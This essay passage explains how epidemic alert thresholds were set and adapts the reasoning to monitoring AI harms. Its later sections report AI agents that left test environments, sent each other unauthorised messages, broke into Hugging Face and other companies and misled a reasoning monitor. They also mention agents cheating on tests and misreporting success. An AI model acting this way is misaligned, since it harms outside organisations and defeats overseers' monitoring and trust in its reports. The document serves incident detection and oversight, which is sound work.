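After an analyst corrects an indicator, someone has to decide what value is high enough to act on. Yang and colleagues found that public dashboards rarely explained why a government had chosen its indicator or thresholds, and they suspected that many thresholds came from expert opinion. Austin's team published its whole calculation, so we can see which parts were measured and which were chosen.

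### How Austin arrived at 10, 20 and 120

Austin's leaders agreed on two goals early on. They wanted to keep the hospitals from running out of room, and to spend as few days as possible under costly restrictions. Yang and colleagues turned these goals into a problem that a computer could solve:

- input: the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions
- constraint: at least a 95 percent chance that the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care never exceeds 331, the number of beds set aside for them
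- objective: the lowest total cost of restrictions over a year
- result: the levels of admissions at which the city changes stage

The total cost is the sum of the costs of each day. A day in the blue stage, the mildest, has a cost of 1, a day in yellow 10, a day in orange 100 and a day in red 1,000, so ten days in orange add up to the same cost as one in red. The factor of ten is a modelling choice, and a different factor could have led to different triggers.

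Intensive care set the limit because it would fill up first. The hospitals had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, and by August 2020 about 30 percent of their COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. At that rate, if all 1,500 beds were full, about 450 patients would have needed the 331 intensive care beds.

Yang and colleagues simulated 300 possible epidemics in Austin between October 2020 and September 2021. The assumed effect of each stage came from the city's hospital data. Blue cut transmission by about 51 percent compared with no measures, and red by about 78 percent. The simulated city had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks, so that businesses would not close and reopen every few days. A program then searched for the cheapest triggers that kept at least 95 percent of the epidemics within the 331 beds, and found 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. Yang and colleagues tested these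 triggers on 300 new epidemics, because triggers can do well on the original 300 just by fitting chance patterns in them.

Admissions were the best input because case counts depended on testing and deaths came weeks late (see the first section). The number of patients in hospital was also less suitable because it depends on how long they stay, which varies with their age and whether they have somewhere to go afterwards. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) had already used admissions in a simpler two-stage system for Austin.

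Data on outpatients with new, mild symptoms can give a still earlier signal. In the simulations in *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making*, these data generally peaked before hospital admissions did, but they were noisy if the system captured only a small share of these patients. A city also has to build such a system before the wave arrives. Hospital data remained available longer than most other sources. When the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, they became the only COVID-19 data available for every county, according to *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023).

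The best trigger depends heavily on assumptions about how people will behave. In the two-stage system, Duque and colleagues first assumed that the city could cut transmission to vulnerable people by 95 percent. The best trigger for a lockdown in summer 2020 was then 80 admissions a day. If the city could cut transmission by only 80 percent, the best trigger fell to 30. A compromise trigger of 50 would have been too cautious in the first case, adding more than 150 days of lockdown, and probably too lax in the second.

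### Five rules in one simulated city

Yang and colleagues ran four other rules on the same 300 test epidemics. Two were variants of their own rule. The other two came from France's alert system and from criteria the Harvard Global Health Institute proposed for reopening schools and businesses.

| Rule | Red stage begins when | Median days in red | Chance of needing more than 331 beds |
|---|---|---|---|
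| Austin, four stages | admissions average more than 120 a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Austin, yellow and red only | admissions average more than 90 a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Austin, protecting total hospital beds | admissions average more than 200 a day | 0 | 20% |
| France | COVID-19 patients fill more than 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | new cases average more than 25 a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

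All of these figures are model results, and Austin never tried the other four rules. In the model, France's rule led to more overcrowding and more days of restrictions than Austin's because it responded late. Its threshold of 60 percent of 331 beds is 199 patients, and by the time that many people are in intensive care, many of those who will need the next beds have already caught the virus. The epidemic is also larger by then, so it takes more days of restrictions to bring down.

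Under Harvard's rule, intensive care never exceeded capacity, and in the median simulation it peaked at 122 patients, little more than a third of the beds. Yang and colleagues count the 28 additional days in red as unnecessary, which follows from their goals. But a rule that keeps hospitals emptier also prevents infections and deaths, and their objective did not include that benefit. A city that wanted to minimise deaths could reasonably have preferred Harvard's rule.

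The comparison favours Austin in other ways too. The team judged all the rules using the same model and two goals it had used to tune Austin's triggers. France's actual system also required high case numbers before a region entered the top stage, but the simulation used only the intensive care criterion. The difference between two and four stages is more convincing, because the team optimised both versions in the same way. Removing the blue and orange stages raised the median time in red from 14 days to 65, so milder measures taken early can replace a lot of strict ones later.

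### When the beds ran short

The task force checked its assumptions every week, and its original triggers usually still worked even when they were no longer the best ones. The exception came in October 2020, when staffed beds fell from 331 to 200, so orange and red had to start at lower numbers of admissions.

As the first section described, the city did not announce the lower thresholds until admissions began to climb, though it left enough time to win people over before the change took effect. For a while, residents were presumably looking at thresholds the task force already considered too high. Announcing the change in a quiet month might have looked arbitrary, but the city could have said from the beginning that its thresholds assumed 331 staffed beds and would fall if the number of beds did. The change would then have followed a published rule.

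The real red stage lasted 48 days, from 23 December to 9 February. In the simulations, 90 percent of runs had between 0 and 16 days in red. Those runs assumed 331 beds and the higher triggers, so the gap does not refute the model, but the median of 14 days is not a forecast of that winter.

Yang and colleagues offer two further signs that the system worked. By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which contains Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The Austin area also spent fewer days under state-ordered restrictions that winter than any of the state's other 21 hospital regions. But Austin differs from the rest of Texas in many ways besides its alert system. The system also depended on good data. If hospitals report late or inconsistently, the alarm will be late or false, much as incomplete records put Lombardy in the red zone.

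### The CDC's Community Levels

Austin designed its triggers for one city, whereas the US CDC's 2022 COVID-19 Community Levels applied a single rule to every county in the country. The agency first checked whether a county had at least 200 new cases per 100,000 people in the past week. Below 200, the county was at high risk if it had at least 20 new hospital admissions per 100,000 that week, or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15 percent of its staffed beds. At 200 or more, the limits dropped to 10 admissions and 10 percent of beds. A county with 12 admissions per 100,000 could therefore move to high risk just because its cases rose from 150 to 250 per 100,000.

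The CDC chose these indicators because they correlated with intensive care use and deaths three weeks later. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023), in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, point out that interventions take about that long to affect severe illness, so a warning with much shorter notice would come too late. But the CDC did not pick the limits to match any particular death rate, and nobody could say exactly what "high" predicted. Yaesoubi, You and colleagues (2023), in *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations*, similarly object that the levels had no explicit link to whether local hospitals would run out of capacity.

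In *Forecasting Local Surges in COVID-19 Hospitalizations through Adaptive Decision Tree Classifiers*, Murray-Watson, Guaracha and colleagues (2026) tested how well the levels worked as a warning. They divided the country into about 800 areas with their own hospitals and defined a surge as more than 15 COVID-19 patients in hospital per 100,000 people. For each week from March to November 2022, they compared an area's level with its hospital occupancy three weeks later.

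The levels correctly predicted a new surge in 79 percent of the weeks when an area was below the surge line but would be above it three weeks later. In areas that were below the line and stayed there, they gave a false warning 18 percent of the time. They were least accurate at the end of a surge, when they still predicted high occupancy in 56 percent of the weeks when it was about to fall below the line.

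Whether the levels are accurate enough depends on how common surges are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calm areas are about to have a surge. The levels would trigger correct warnings for 79 of these and false warnings for 162 of the other 900, so about one warning in three would be right. That may be enough to justify handing out free tests but not closing restaurants.

Murray-Watson and colleagues proposed statistical models that learn new limits every week, and concluded that these predicted high occupancy better than the Community Levels did. The models caught only 63 to 77 percent of new surges, slightly fewer than the CDC's rule. They did better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is loose because the models appear to have been run over a longer period, but it shows why a single accuracy score is a poor way to choose an alarm. Between July 2020 and November 2022, 78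 percent of weekly observations were above the surge line, so a program that predicted a surge everywhere, every week, would have been right 78 percent of the time.

A fixed limit can also become outdated. Bilinski and colleagues tested a simple rule that labelled a state high-risk if it had at least 5 admissions per 100,000 people a week, and checked whether weekly deaths exceeded 1 per 100,000 three weeks later. The rule was more than 90 percent accurate in three of the quarters they studied, but less than 50 percent accurate in the middle of 2022, because the same number of admissions then led to fewer deaths.

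### How sure to be before acting

Austin's rule had a hard limit, the number of beds. Without one, a threshold has to come from comparing the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed outbreak. Bilinski and colleagues show how to do this with a short formula. Suppose *p* is the probability that a severe wave is coming. Acting brings a net benefit *B* if the wave comes and wastes a cost *C* if it does not. It is worth acting when

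*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *w* stands for *B* ÷ *C*, this is the same as

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *w*)

When the benefit of acting in time equals the harm of a false alarm, *w* is 1 and officials should act once a wave is more likely than not. If the benefit is twice the harm, they should act once the probability reaches one third. If it is half the harm, they should wait until the probability reaches two thirds. The same forecast can therefore justify giving out masks but not closing schools.

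Bilinski and colleagues combined this formula with a model that they refitted every week to the latest data on admissions and deaths. It classified future death rates correctly more often than the Community Levels did, by about 12 percentage points for states and about 6 for counties. In their simulations, the method brought no gain when the relation between admissions and deaths stayed constant. It did worse than fixed limits when waves were extremely sharp, because the model then had too few recent examples near the threshold to learn from. They describe such measures as a fire alarm for a surge that has already begun rather than a forecast of the next one.

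### A simple statistical alarm

The thresholds so far assume that officials know what level would be dangerous. When they don't, they can ask whether a count is unusual compared with its own past. The simplest version is the z-score:

z = (this week's count − recent mean) ÷ recent standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the count normally varies. Suppose a clinic usually sees 20 patients with fever a week, with a standard deviation of 5, and sees 33 this week. The z-score is (33 − 20) ÷ 5 = 2.6. This would trigger an alarm set at 2 but not one set at 3.

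A threshold of 2 detects outbreaks sooner than a threshold of 3 but raises more false alarms. If normal counts follow a bell curve, chance alone pushes the score above 2 about once in 44 weeks and above 3 about once in 14 years. Suppose an outbreak begins and the count grows by 10 percent a week from 20. Measured against the old baseline, the count passes 30 in the fifth week, which sets off the alarm at 2, and passes 35 in the sixth, which sets off the alarm at 3. In this example, the higher threshold delays the alarm by one week and greatly reduces false alarms, which is probably a good tradeoff for a clinic with a single count to follow.

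Real alarms do much worse than a bell curve suggests. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (2022) tested many signals of coming COVID-19 outbreaks, including internet searches. In one test, alarms based on states' confirmed cases came early for 91 of 264 outbreaks, came at the same time or late for 74, and missed 99. There were also 219 false alarms, 214 of which were followed by no increase at all. The paper's best state-level internet signal was the Google search "How long does covid last?", which gave early warning of 128 of 202 outbreaks and missed 43.

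The baseline can hide slow growth. If the clinic always compares this week with the previous eight, the mean and standard deviation rise along with the outbreak. With steady growth of 10 percent a week, the z-score settles at about 2.15 whether the clinic is seeing 40 patients or 4,000, so an alarm set at 3 would never sound. Keeping a fixed baseline from before the growth began avoids this, but only if someone knows when it began. The formula also fails when the usual count is close to zero, as it is for rare events.

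### Ranking five million numbers a day

An alert threshold that suits one clinic produces too many alerts to manage when a program applies it to every count in a country. With five million data points a day, a z-score threshold of 3 would trigger about 6,750 alerts by chance, and a threshold of 2 about 114,000. The Delphi group's tens of thousands of daily alerts, described earlier, came from z-scores. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number, but the quality and volume of the data kept changing, so somebody would have had to reset the thresholds constantly.

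The group ranks data points from most to least surprising, and reviewers start at the top instead of checking whether each point exceeds a limit. They no longer need one limit that suits both a large city and a rural county, but they still decide where on the list to stop. Joshi and colleagues treat reviewers' willingness to continue down the list as a measure of whether the system is useful.

Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers using the finished system recorded 54 times as many noteworthy events per minute as they had while browsing the data by hand. Most of the improvement came from no longer having to search. One reviewer described having spent a good deal of time scrolling, sorting and documenting. The finished system was about five times as fast as an earlier, bare version of the ranked list.

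The figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The trial had no complete list of real outbreaks and data errors, so nobody could calculate what share of them the reviewers had found. There are some signs of quality, since reviewers did not have to correct any of their records and noticed patterns they had not recorded with the old method, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several counties of Puerto Rico. But a system could raise the number of events per minute by encouraging people to record less important ones.

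Ranking is suited to deciding where people look, but it can't replace a threshold in a binding rule about when a government must act. Some county tops the list every day, even in a quiet summer, and its position depends on what is happening everywhere else. A court could not uphold a curfew on the grounds that a district was the third most surprising in the country.

### What a threshold for AI systems would need

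These examples suggest that a threshold needs an indicator, a baseline, either a capacity limit or an agreed cost, and a prepared action. All four are difficult in AI monitoring.

An indicator has to be related to the harm that people want to avoid. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* calls one data series a leading indicator of another if its values are strongly related to the other's later values. Austin could establish this relationship for admissions because it also had daily counts of intensive care patients. For AI, Gray Swan's cheating rate is precise and easy to repeat, but we don't know whether an agent that cheats in 8 percent of test runs does ten times as much damage in real offices as one that cheats in 0.8 percent. To find out, someone would need test results and records of harm for the same models over the same period.

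The baseline has to describe normal conditions, which change whenever a provider replaces a model. Eight weeks of data on the old model may be of little use for judging the new one. Refitting the threshold every week, as Bilinski and colleagues did, requires outcomes that are known within a few weeks, but news reports of AI incidents can take months to appear. Growing use causes the same problem as the slowly growing outbreak in the clinic. If incidents rise by a steady 10 percent a week, a rolling z-score stays flat whether the cause is more users or a worsening product.

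Simulated epidemics could make up for a short record of real ones. Yaesoubi and colleagues simulated nearly 300,000 local epidemics, kept the 7,500 consistent with American data, and used 2,000 of these to derive warning rules that allowed for variants nobody had yet seen. They could do this because epidemiologists know roughly how a respiratory virus spreads. There is no comparable model of how a fault in an AI agent turns into harm across thousands of companies, so simulated AI incidents would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation.

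A capacity limit is the hardest element to find for AI systems. In Austin, the 332nd intensive care patient would have been much worse off than the 331st, because no bed would have been left. Few AI harms get suddenly worse at a particular number of cases. The twentieth person to receive dangerous medical advice is harmed as much as the nineteenth. Some limits apply to the response, such as the number of conversations a provider's staff can review in a day, but exceeding them means that monitoring is overloaded, not that the harm has become intolerable. Most AI thresholds will therefore have to be based on an agreed judgement of how serious the harm is.

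The formula for *p* shows what such an agreement would look like. Suppose a provider's medical chatbot normally leads to 20 confirmed complaints of dangerous advice a week from 3 million conversations, with a standard deviation of 5, and this week there are 33. If the number of conversations has grown to 5 million, about 33 complaints are expected. If it has not grown, the z-score is 2.6 and the provider has to decide what to do. Having staff read a few hundred conversations costs little compared with the benefit of finding a real fault. If the benefit is 99 times the cost, they should start reading when the probability of a fault reaches 1 percent. Switching off medical answers would deprive millions of people of advice that is mostly good. If the benefit of switching them off is only four times the cost, the provider should wait until the probability reaches 20 percent.

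It is difficult to settle who should set the ratio at 4, because a provider bears most of the losses from switching the feature off, while its users bear most of the harm from leaving it on. In Austin, elected officials, hospitals and health authorities sat on the same task force and had to agree on the goals before the modellers began.

Finally, an alert needs a prepared response. *WHO Global Situational Alert System* (McMenamin, Kolmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the World Health Organization assessed 237 countries and territories every week from May 2021 to June 2022. A program predicted deaths over the next five weeks and assigned a level, which staff then adjusted for factors such as pressure on hospitals, armed conflict or a coming mass gathering. Countries at a high level or above went on a watchlist already followed by people who could provide money and supplies. The system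 supported the release of more than $27 million, 450,000 rapid tests and 6,000 oxygen concentrators.

The WHO preferred false alarms to misses, so it set a low bar for alerts. Only 12 of the countries that reported data had none between July 2021 and June 2022. A low bar is reasonable when the response is an offer of help. In a typical week, 44 percent of the alerts depended on information that staff added to the reported cases and deaths. Warning times varied widely. Many European countries went on the watchlist more than two months before their cases peaked, while many African countries went on it two weeks or less before.

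The CDC needed three weeks' warning because restrictions take that long to reduce severe illness. An AI provider can switch off a feature or return to an older model within hours, so its thresholds can wait for evidence much closer to the harm, which should mean fewer false alarms. This holds only for systems that run on the provider's own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for these models early warning is as valuable as it was in the pandemic, although there are fewer ways to act on it.

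### Triggers that already exist

Several rules already require someone to act when an AI system reaches some limit. None has all four elements.

| Trigger | Indicator | Baseline | Limit or agreed cost | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident" in the EU's AI Act | One event with a severe outcome | None | Legislators chose the outcomes, but no tolerable number of events | A report, then an investigation by the provider |
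| Incident laws in California and New York | One critical safety incident | None | Only extreme dangers count | A report to the state |
| Developers' capability levels | Results of tests, mostly before release | None for harm in use | The company chooses the level | Stronger safeguards |
| Providers' misuse detection | Flagged conversations or accounts | Known to the provider but rarely published | Usually secret | A refusal, a review or a closed account |

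The EU's definition works well for harms such as death, where a single case deserves an investigation regardless of how many came before. But each incident starts the same procedure, and the Act sets no number of incidents at which a product has to come off the market. If one hiring tool caused 40 serious incidents and another caused one, the law's threshold would not distinguish between the tools, and only the officials reading the reports would notice the difference. A harm too mild to qualify can also affect any number of people without starting the procedure. If a chatbot gave half a million people slightly wrong advice about a medicine, and all of them recovered quickly, there might be no serious incident to report.

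Capability levels are internal limits that several large developers have published. The company commits to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model could, for example, give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Of the triggers in the table, this one has the best-prepared action, since the company must decide on the safeguards in advance. But capability levels measure what a model could do, so they are closer to a laboratory study of a new variant than to a count of patients. The harm a model causes in use can double without any change in its capability level.

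Misuse detection responds quickly to events after deployment. For instance, Anthropic closed the accounts behind the spam network that Clio had revealed. Outsiders usually can't tell how many flagged conversations it takes for a provider to close an account, or whether that number has changed since last year. Providers have good reason to keep the limit secret, because attackers could use it to work out how much they can get away with. They could still tell a regulator the limit in confidence, along with the date of each change.

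Some published AI figures look like triggers but have no threshold. For example, OpenAI published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, but did not name a percentage at which it would act. Abraham and colleagues' six phases and Mengesha and colleagues' four trajectories are closer to triggers because they grade the response, as Austin's colours did. But they attach only general advice to each grade, such as an urgent response or continued monitoring, whereas Austin had specific measures ready for each colour.

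California's monitoring of self-driving cars is probably the closest parallel to Austin's system. Mandatory collision reports provide an indicator, which can be divided by recorded miles to give a crash rate. Several years of data provide a baseline, and the state can withdraw a company's permit, but there is no agreed crash rate at which it would do so. The rate for human drivers is an obvious candidate, provided that both counts include the same kinds of collision. Companies report even minor bumps involving their test cars, while many drivers never report theirs.

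## Detecting rare events

Severe AI incidents, such as deaths or break-ins, are mostly too rare to plot on a dashboard, which was the first objection to building one. They may happen a few times a year or never. But a large provider could count minor failures every day, so a dashboard could plot those.

### Counting minor failures

Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the coding sessions that Zhang analysed for Transluce. At that rate, a provider that examines 10,000 random sessions a day should find about 200 such cases, and chance would rarely move the count below 172 or above 228. If a new model raised the rate to 3 percent, the count would rise to about 300 on the first day.

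AI models can search those sessions so that people don't have to read them all. OpenAI uses models as judges to find conversations that breach its rules of behaviour. It found that breaches were about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. Checking those conversations first finds more breaches for the same effort, but estimating the overall rate still requires a random sample.

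Outsiders can count some minor failures too. The Loss of Control Observatory collects posts on X in which users report that an AI lied to them or ignored their instructions. It found more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to AInauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds* (2026). If June had 155 cases, July would rarely exceed 180 by chance, so the rise in reports is real, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into another company, and people who read about it were probably more likely to post about their own experiences.

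### What a clean record allows

For severe events, the usual result of a search is that it finds nothing. Suppose a provider examines *n* sessions and none contains a severe event. If each session has the same probability *p* of producing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

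(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A million sessions without a severe event are consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per million. At that rate, a service with a billion sessions would have 3,000 severe events. The provider would need three billion sessions without a severe event to lower that limit to one per billion. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the provider can't establish that from the record.

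The formula also assumes that the provider would have recognised any event that occurred, and that future sessions will resemble past ones. A new model or a new group of users can suddenly make the second assumption false.

Empty months in an incident database are even weaker evidence of safety. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied averaged 0.59 a month. If that rate were constant, chance alone would leave 56 percent of months empty, almost exactly the share they found. An official who took an empty month as a sign of safer cars would have mistaken chance variation for improvement. Mengesha and colleagues list treating sparse data as an absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts.

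### Waiting for the fourth case

When events occur independently at an average rate of *m* a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* events in a month:

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Suppose severe events normally average one a month and an alarm sounds when a month has four or more. At that rate, a month has a 1.9 percent chance of setting off the alarm, so a false alarm occurs about every 53 months. If the true rate doubles to two a month, the chance rises only to 14 percent, and the alarm takes an average of seven months to sound.

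With a baseline of 100 events a month, an alarm set at 122 gives false alarms about as rarely. If the rate doubled to 200, the alarm would almost always go off in the first month.

Lowering the first alarm's threshold from four events a month to three would shorten the average wait from seven months to about three, but it would also cause a false alarm roughly once a year. That may be worthwhile if the response is a closer look. The same arithmetic applies to any unit of time. If the baseline is one event a year and the alarm sounds at four in a year, a doubling takes about seven years to catch, and by then the provider will have replaced the model many times.

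### A million false alerts

A provider that doesn't want to wait for reports can search its usage records for severe events. Suppose one session in a million contains such an event, and the provider runs a detector over a billion sessions. The detector catches 99 percent of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless sessions (its false positive rate). It catches 990 of the 1,000 real cases but also flags about a million harmless sessions, so only about one alert in 1,000 is real. At a minute per alert, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to check them all.

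The same detector would work very well for a common condition. If it tested a million people during a wave in which one person in 50 was infected, it would find 19,800 infections and raise 980 false alarms, so 95 percent of its positive results would be correct. As with the CDC's surge warnings, that share depends on how common the condition is.

Running a second detector of the same quality on only the flagged sessions would leave about 980 real cases and 1,000 false ones. About half the alerts would then be real, and a small team could read them all. This works only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and the same passage may well mislead two language models. In 2026, a model's written reasoning misled a monitor in one of a series of incidents that tested all of these methods.

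### How agents left their test environments

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers. They run these tests without some of the safeguards in the released product, and they usually try to isolate the test environment from the internet. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that this isolation had failed and that their agents had entered other organisations' systems.

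The best-documented case began when agents at OpenAI started leaving messages for one another in shared company software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. An alert in June did not stop the tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the software down. The security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed before the people in charge knew what the messages meant.

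By 8 July the agents were online again, looking for answers to a very difficult security test. On 11 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July, and added a week later that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, as well as a few accounts during other tests.

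That statement led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for several developers, had left the connection open. The two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

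Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta had since confirmed a similar case, also in a test by Irregular. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that it did no damage.

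Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given the agents internet access. A chronology by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts. The actions aimed at real people and organisations failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

| Test | When it happened | When the tester knew | When the public knew |
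|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | September |
| Anthropic, three later models | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini | May | By July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |

A public dashboard would have shown none of these break-ins in June, although several had already happened. Plotting them by date of disclosure makes them look like a sudden outbreak in late July, while plotting them by date of occurrence shows that they began in January.

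The number of cases also depends on how they are counted. Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), have the same date and appear to describe the same event. One duplicate hardly matters among 100 incidents, but when the baseline is one a month, it makes the rate appear to double. The Poisson calculation also assumes that events are independent, but at least four companies had cases involving the same testing partner. One could reasonably count those cases as one failure of test security or as eight or more intrusions, and an alarm set at four would sound only under the second count.

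### What the first search missed

The January case was missing from Anthropic's first account. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found those runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as severe.

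This is the two-detector method at full scale, and it seems to have worked, but it doesn't yield a useful rate. Seven runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, though most of those transcripts came from work in which the model had no opportunity to attack anybody. When the British institute gave agents both a hacking task and an open connection, the agents took unsanctioned action in 16 percent of attempts. Behaviour that is extremely rare across all use can be common in the few situations that encourage it, so the choice of denominator matters even more here than it did for chatbots.

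The result also depends on the detectors. When Anthropic ran its monitors on incidents it already knew about, the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the case that worried Anthropic most, in which software published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated the harm as simulated too. Even a perfect score would have proved little, because a monitor that catches four incidents out of four could still have a true sensitivity of only 47 percent. A monitor that weak would catch all four about 5 percent of the time.

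Outsiders found cases that the companies had not made public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered around 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the disused German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Any statistical alarm would have caught that increase, but nobody had set one on an abandoned website. Willison's chronology records that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, searched its sites and found activity by OpenAI's agents. It also records that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

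METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents, but METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

### Near misses

A near miss is an AI hazard that came close to causing harm. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had at least three: the sighting in late May, the alert in June and the outage on 4 July. The first came more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

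OpenAI also found a statistical signal when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model. Agents had probed the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages increasingly often. A daily chart of either behaviour would have shown a rise before anything serious happened. This is the best evidence so far that minor failures can be early signs of severe ones, but OpenAI found it in hindsight, with a monitor it had improved using lessons from the incident. We don't know how often the same rates rise during training without a break-in afterwards. If that happens in nine runs out of ten, a rise would justify checking the records but would rarely justify halting the work.

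Anthropic's experience was less encouraging. Its published safety assessments had already described milder forms of the same behaviour, such as Claude Fable 5 making excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. Yet Anthropic says its tests before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the incidents.

Aviation shows why near-miss reports need to be shared. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a mountain near Washington after misreading an approach procedure. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach a TWA crew, who made the same mistake six weeks later and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States set up a national system for pilots to report such errors confidentially to NASA. NASA does not enforce aviation rules, and prompt reporting can protect a pilot from a penalty for an unintentional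 breach.

AI has no equivalent that covers the whole industry. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents, although the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for disclosure. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that the law should cover such events. Matias and Zhang say that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents or analysing them afterwards. They want to make reporting less burdensome, since New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

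The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a legal duty would begin only once a company knew about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive. A rule could therefore require companies to carry out a minimum search and disclose how many records they examined.

Too many near-miss reports would overwhelm their readers, much as z-score alerts overwhelmed the Delphi group's reviewers. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating and, after a quick review, catalogued only the 18 most interesting incidents. That is a sensible way to decide what to read, but the count depends on METR's judgement of what is interesting, so it should not be plotted as a trend.

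### Pooling the counts

Companies could also detect changes sooner by combining their data. Suppose ten companies each average one severe event a month, for a pooled baseline of ten. An alarm set at 18 events a month would sound falsely about once every 70 months. If the rate doubled at all ten companies, the pooled count would average 20 and the alarm would sound after about six weeks on average, compared with seven months for a company watching only its own count.

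The gain disappears if only one company's product gets worse. The pooled average then rises from 10 to 11, and the alarm takes more than two years to sound. A shared database therefore has to track each company's figures separately as well as the total.

In 2026 the details of the cases would have been more useful than the total number. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta involved the same testing partner and much the same fault, an open connection that should not have been there. The companies began to exchange this information only after a public break-in. If somebody had recognised the January case at the time and told the other companies, they could have checked their connections before the spring.

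### Investigating a single event

Air accident investigators treat a single crash as reason enough to find out what went wrong and to change the aircraft or the procedures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to do the same for their worst incidents, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and examine the training data.

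Investigators can replay an AI incident, unlike a plane crash. They restart the model repeatedly from a chosen point in the record and see how often it does the same thing. Anthropic did this with a research model that had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. In most of the replays the model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck. Investigators can also change one detail before a replay. When they added clues that Claude Opus 4.7 had no authorisation, it went ahead with the attack much less often.

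Rerunning the model in the situation where a rare event occurred can yield hundreds of trials from one event, which greatly reduces the problem of small numbers. The trials estimate how often the model would misbehave in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. They also require complete logs and access to the model, which only the provider can grant.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After the replays and a closer reading, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. If a dashboard had listed the incidents under "configuration error" in July, its maintainers would have had to reclassify them, just as countries revised their recorded causes of death.

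### Forecasting from test samples

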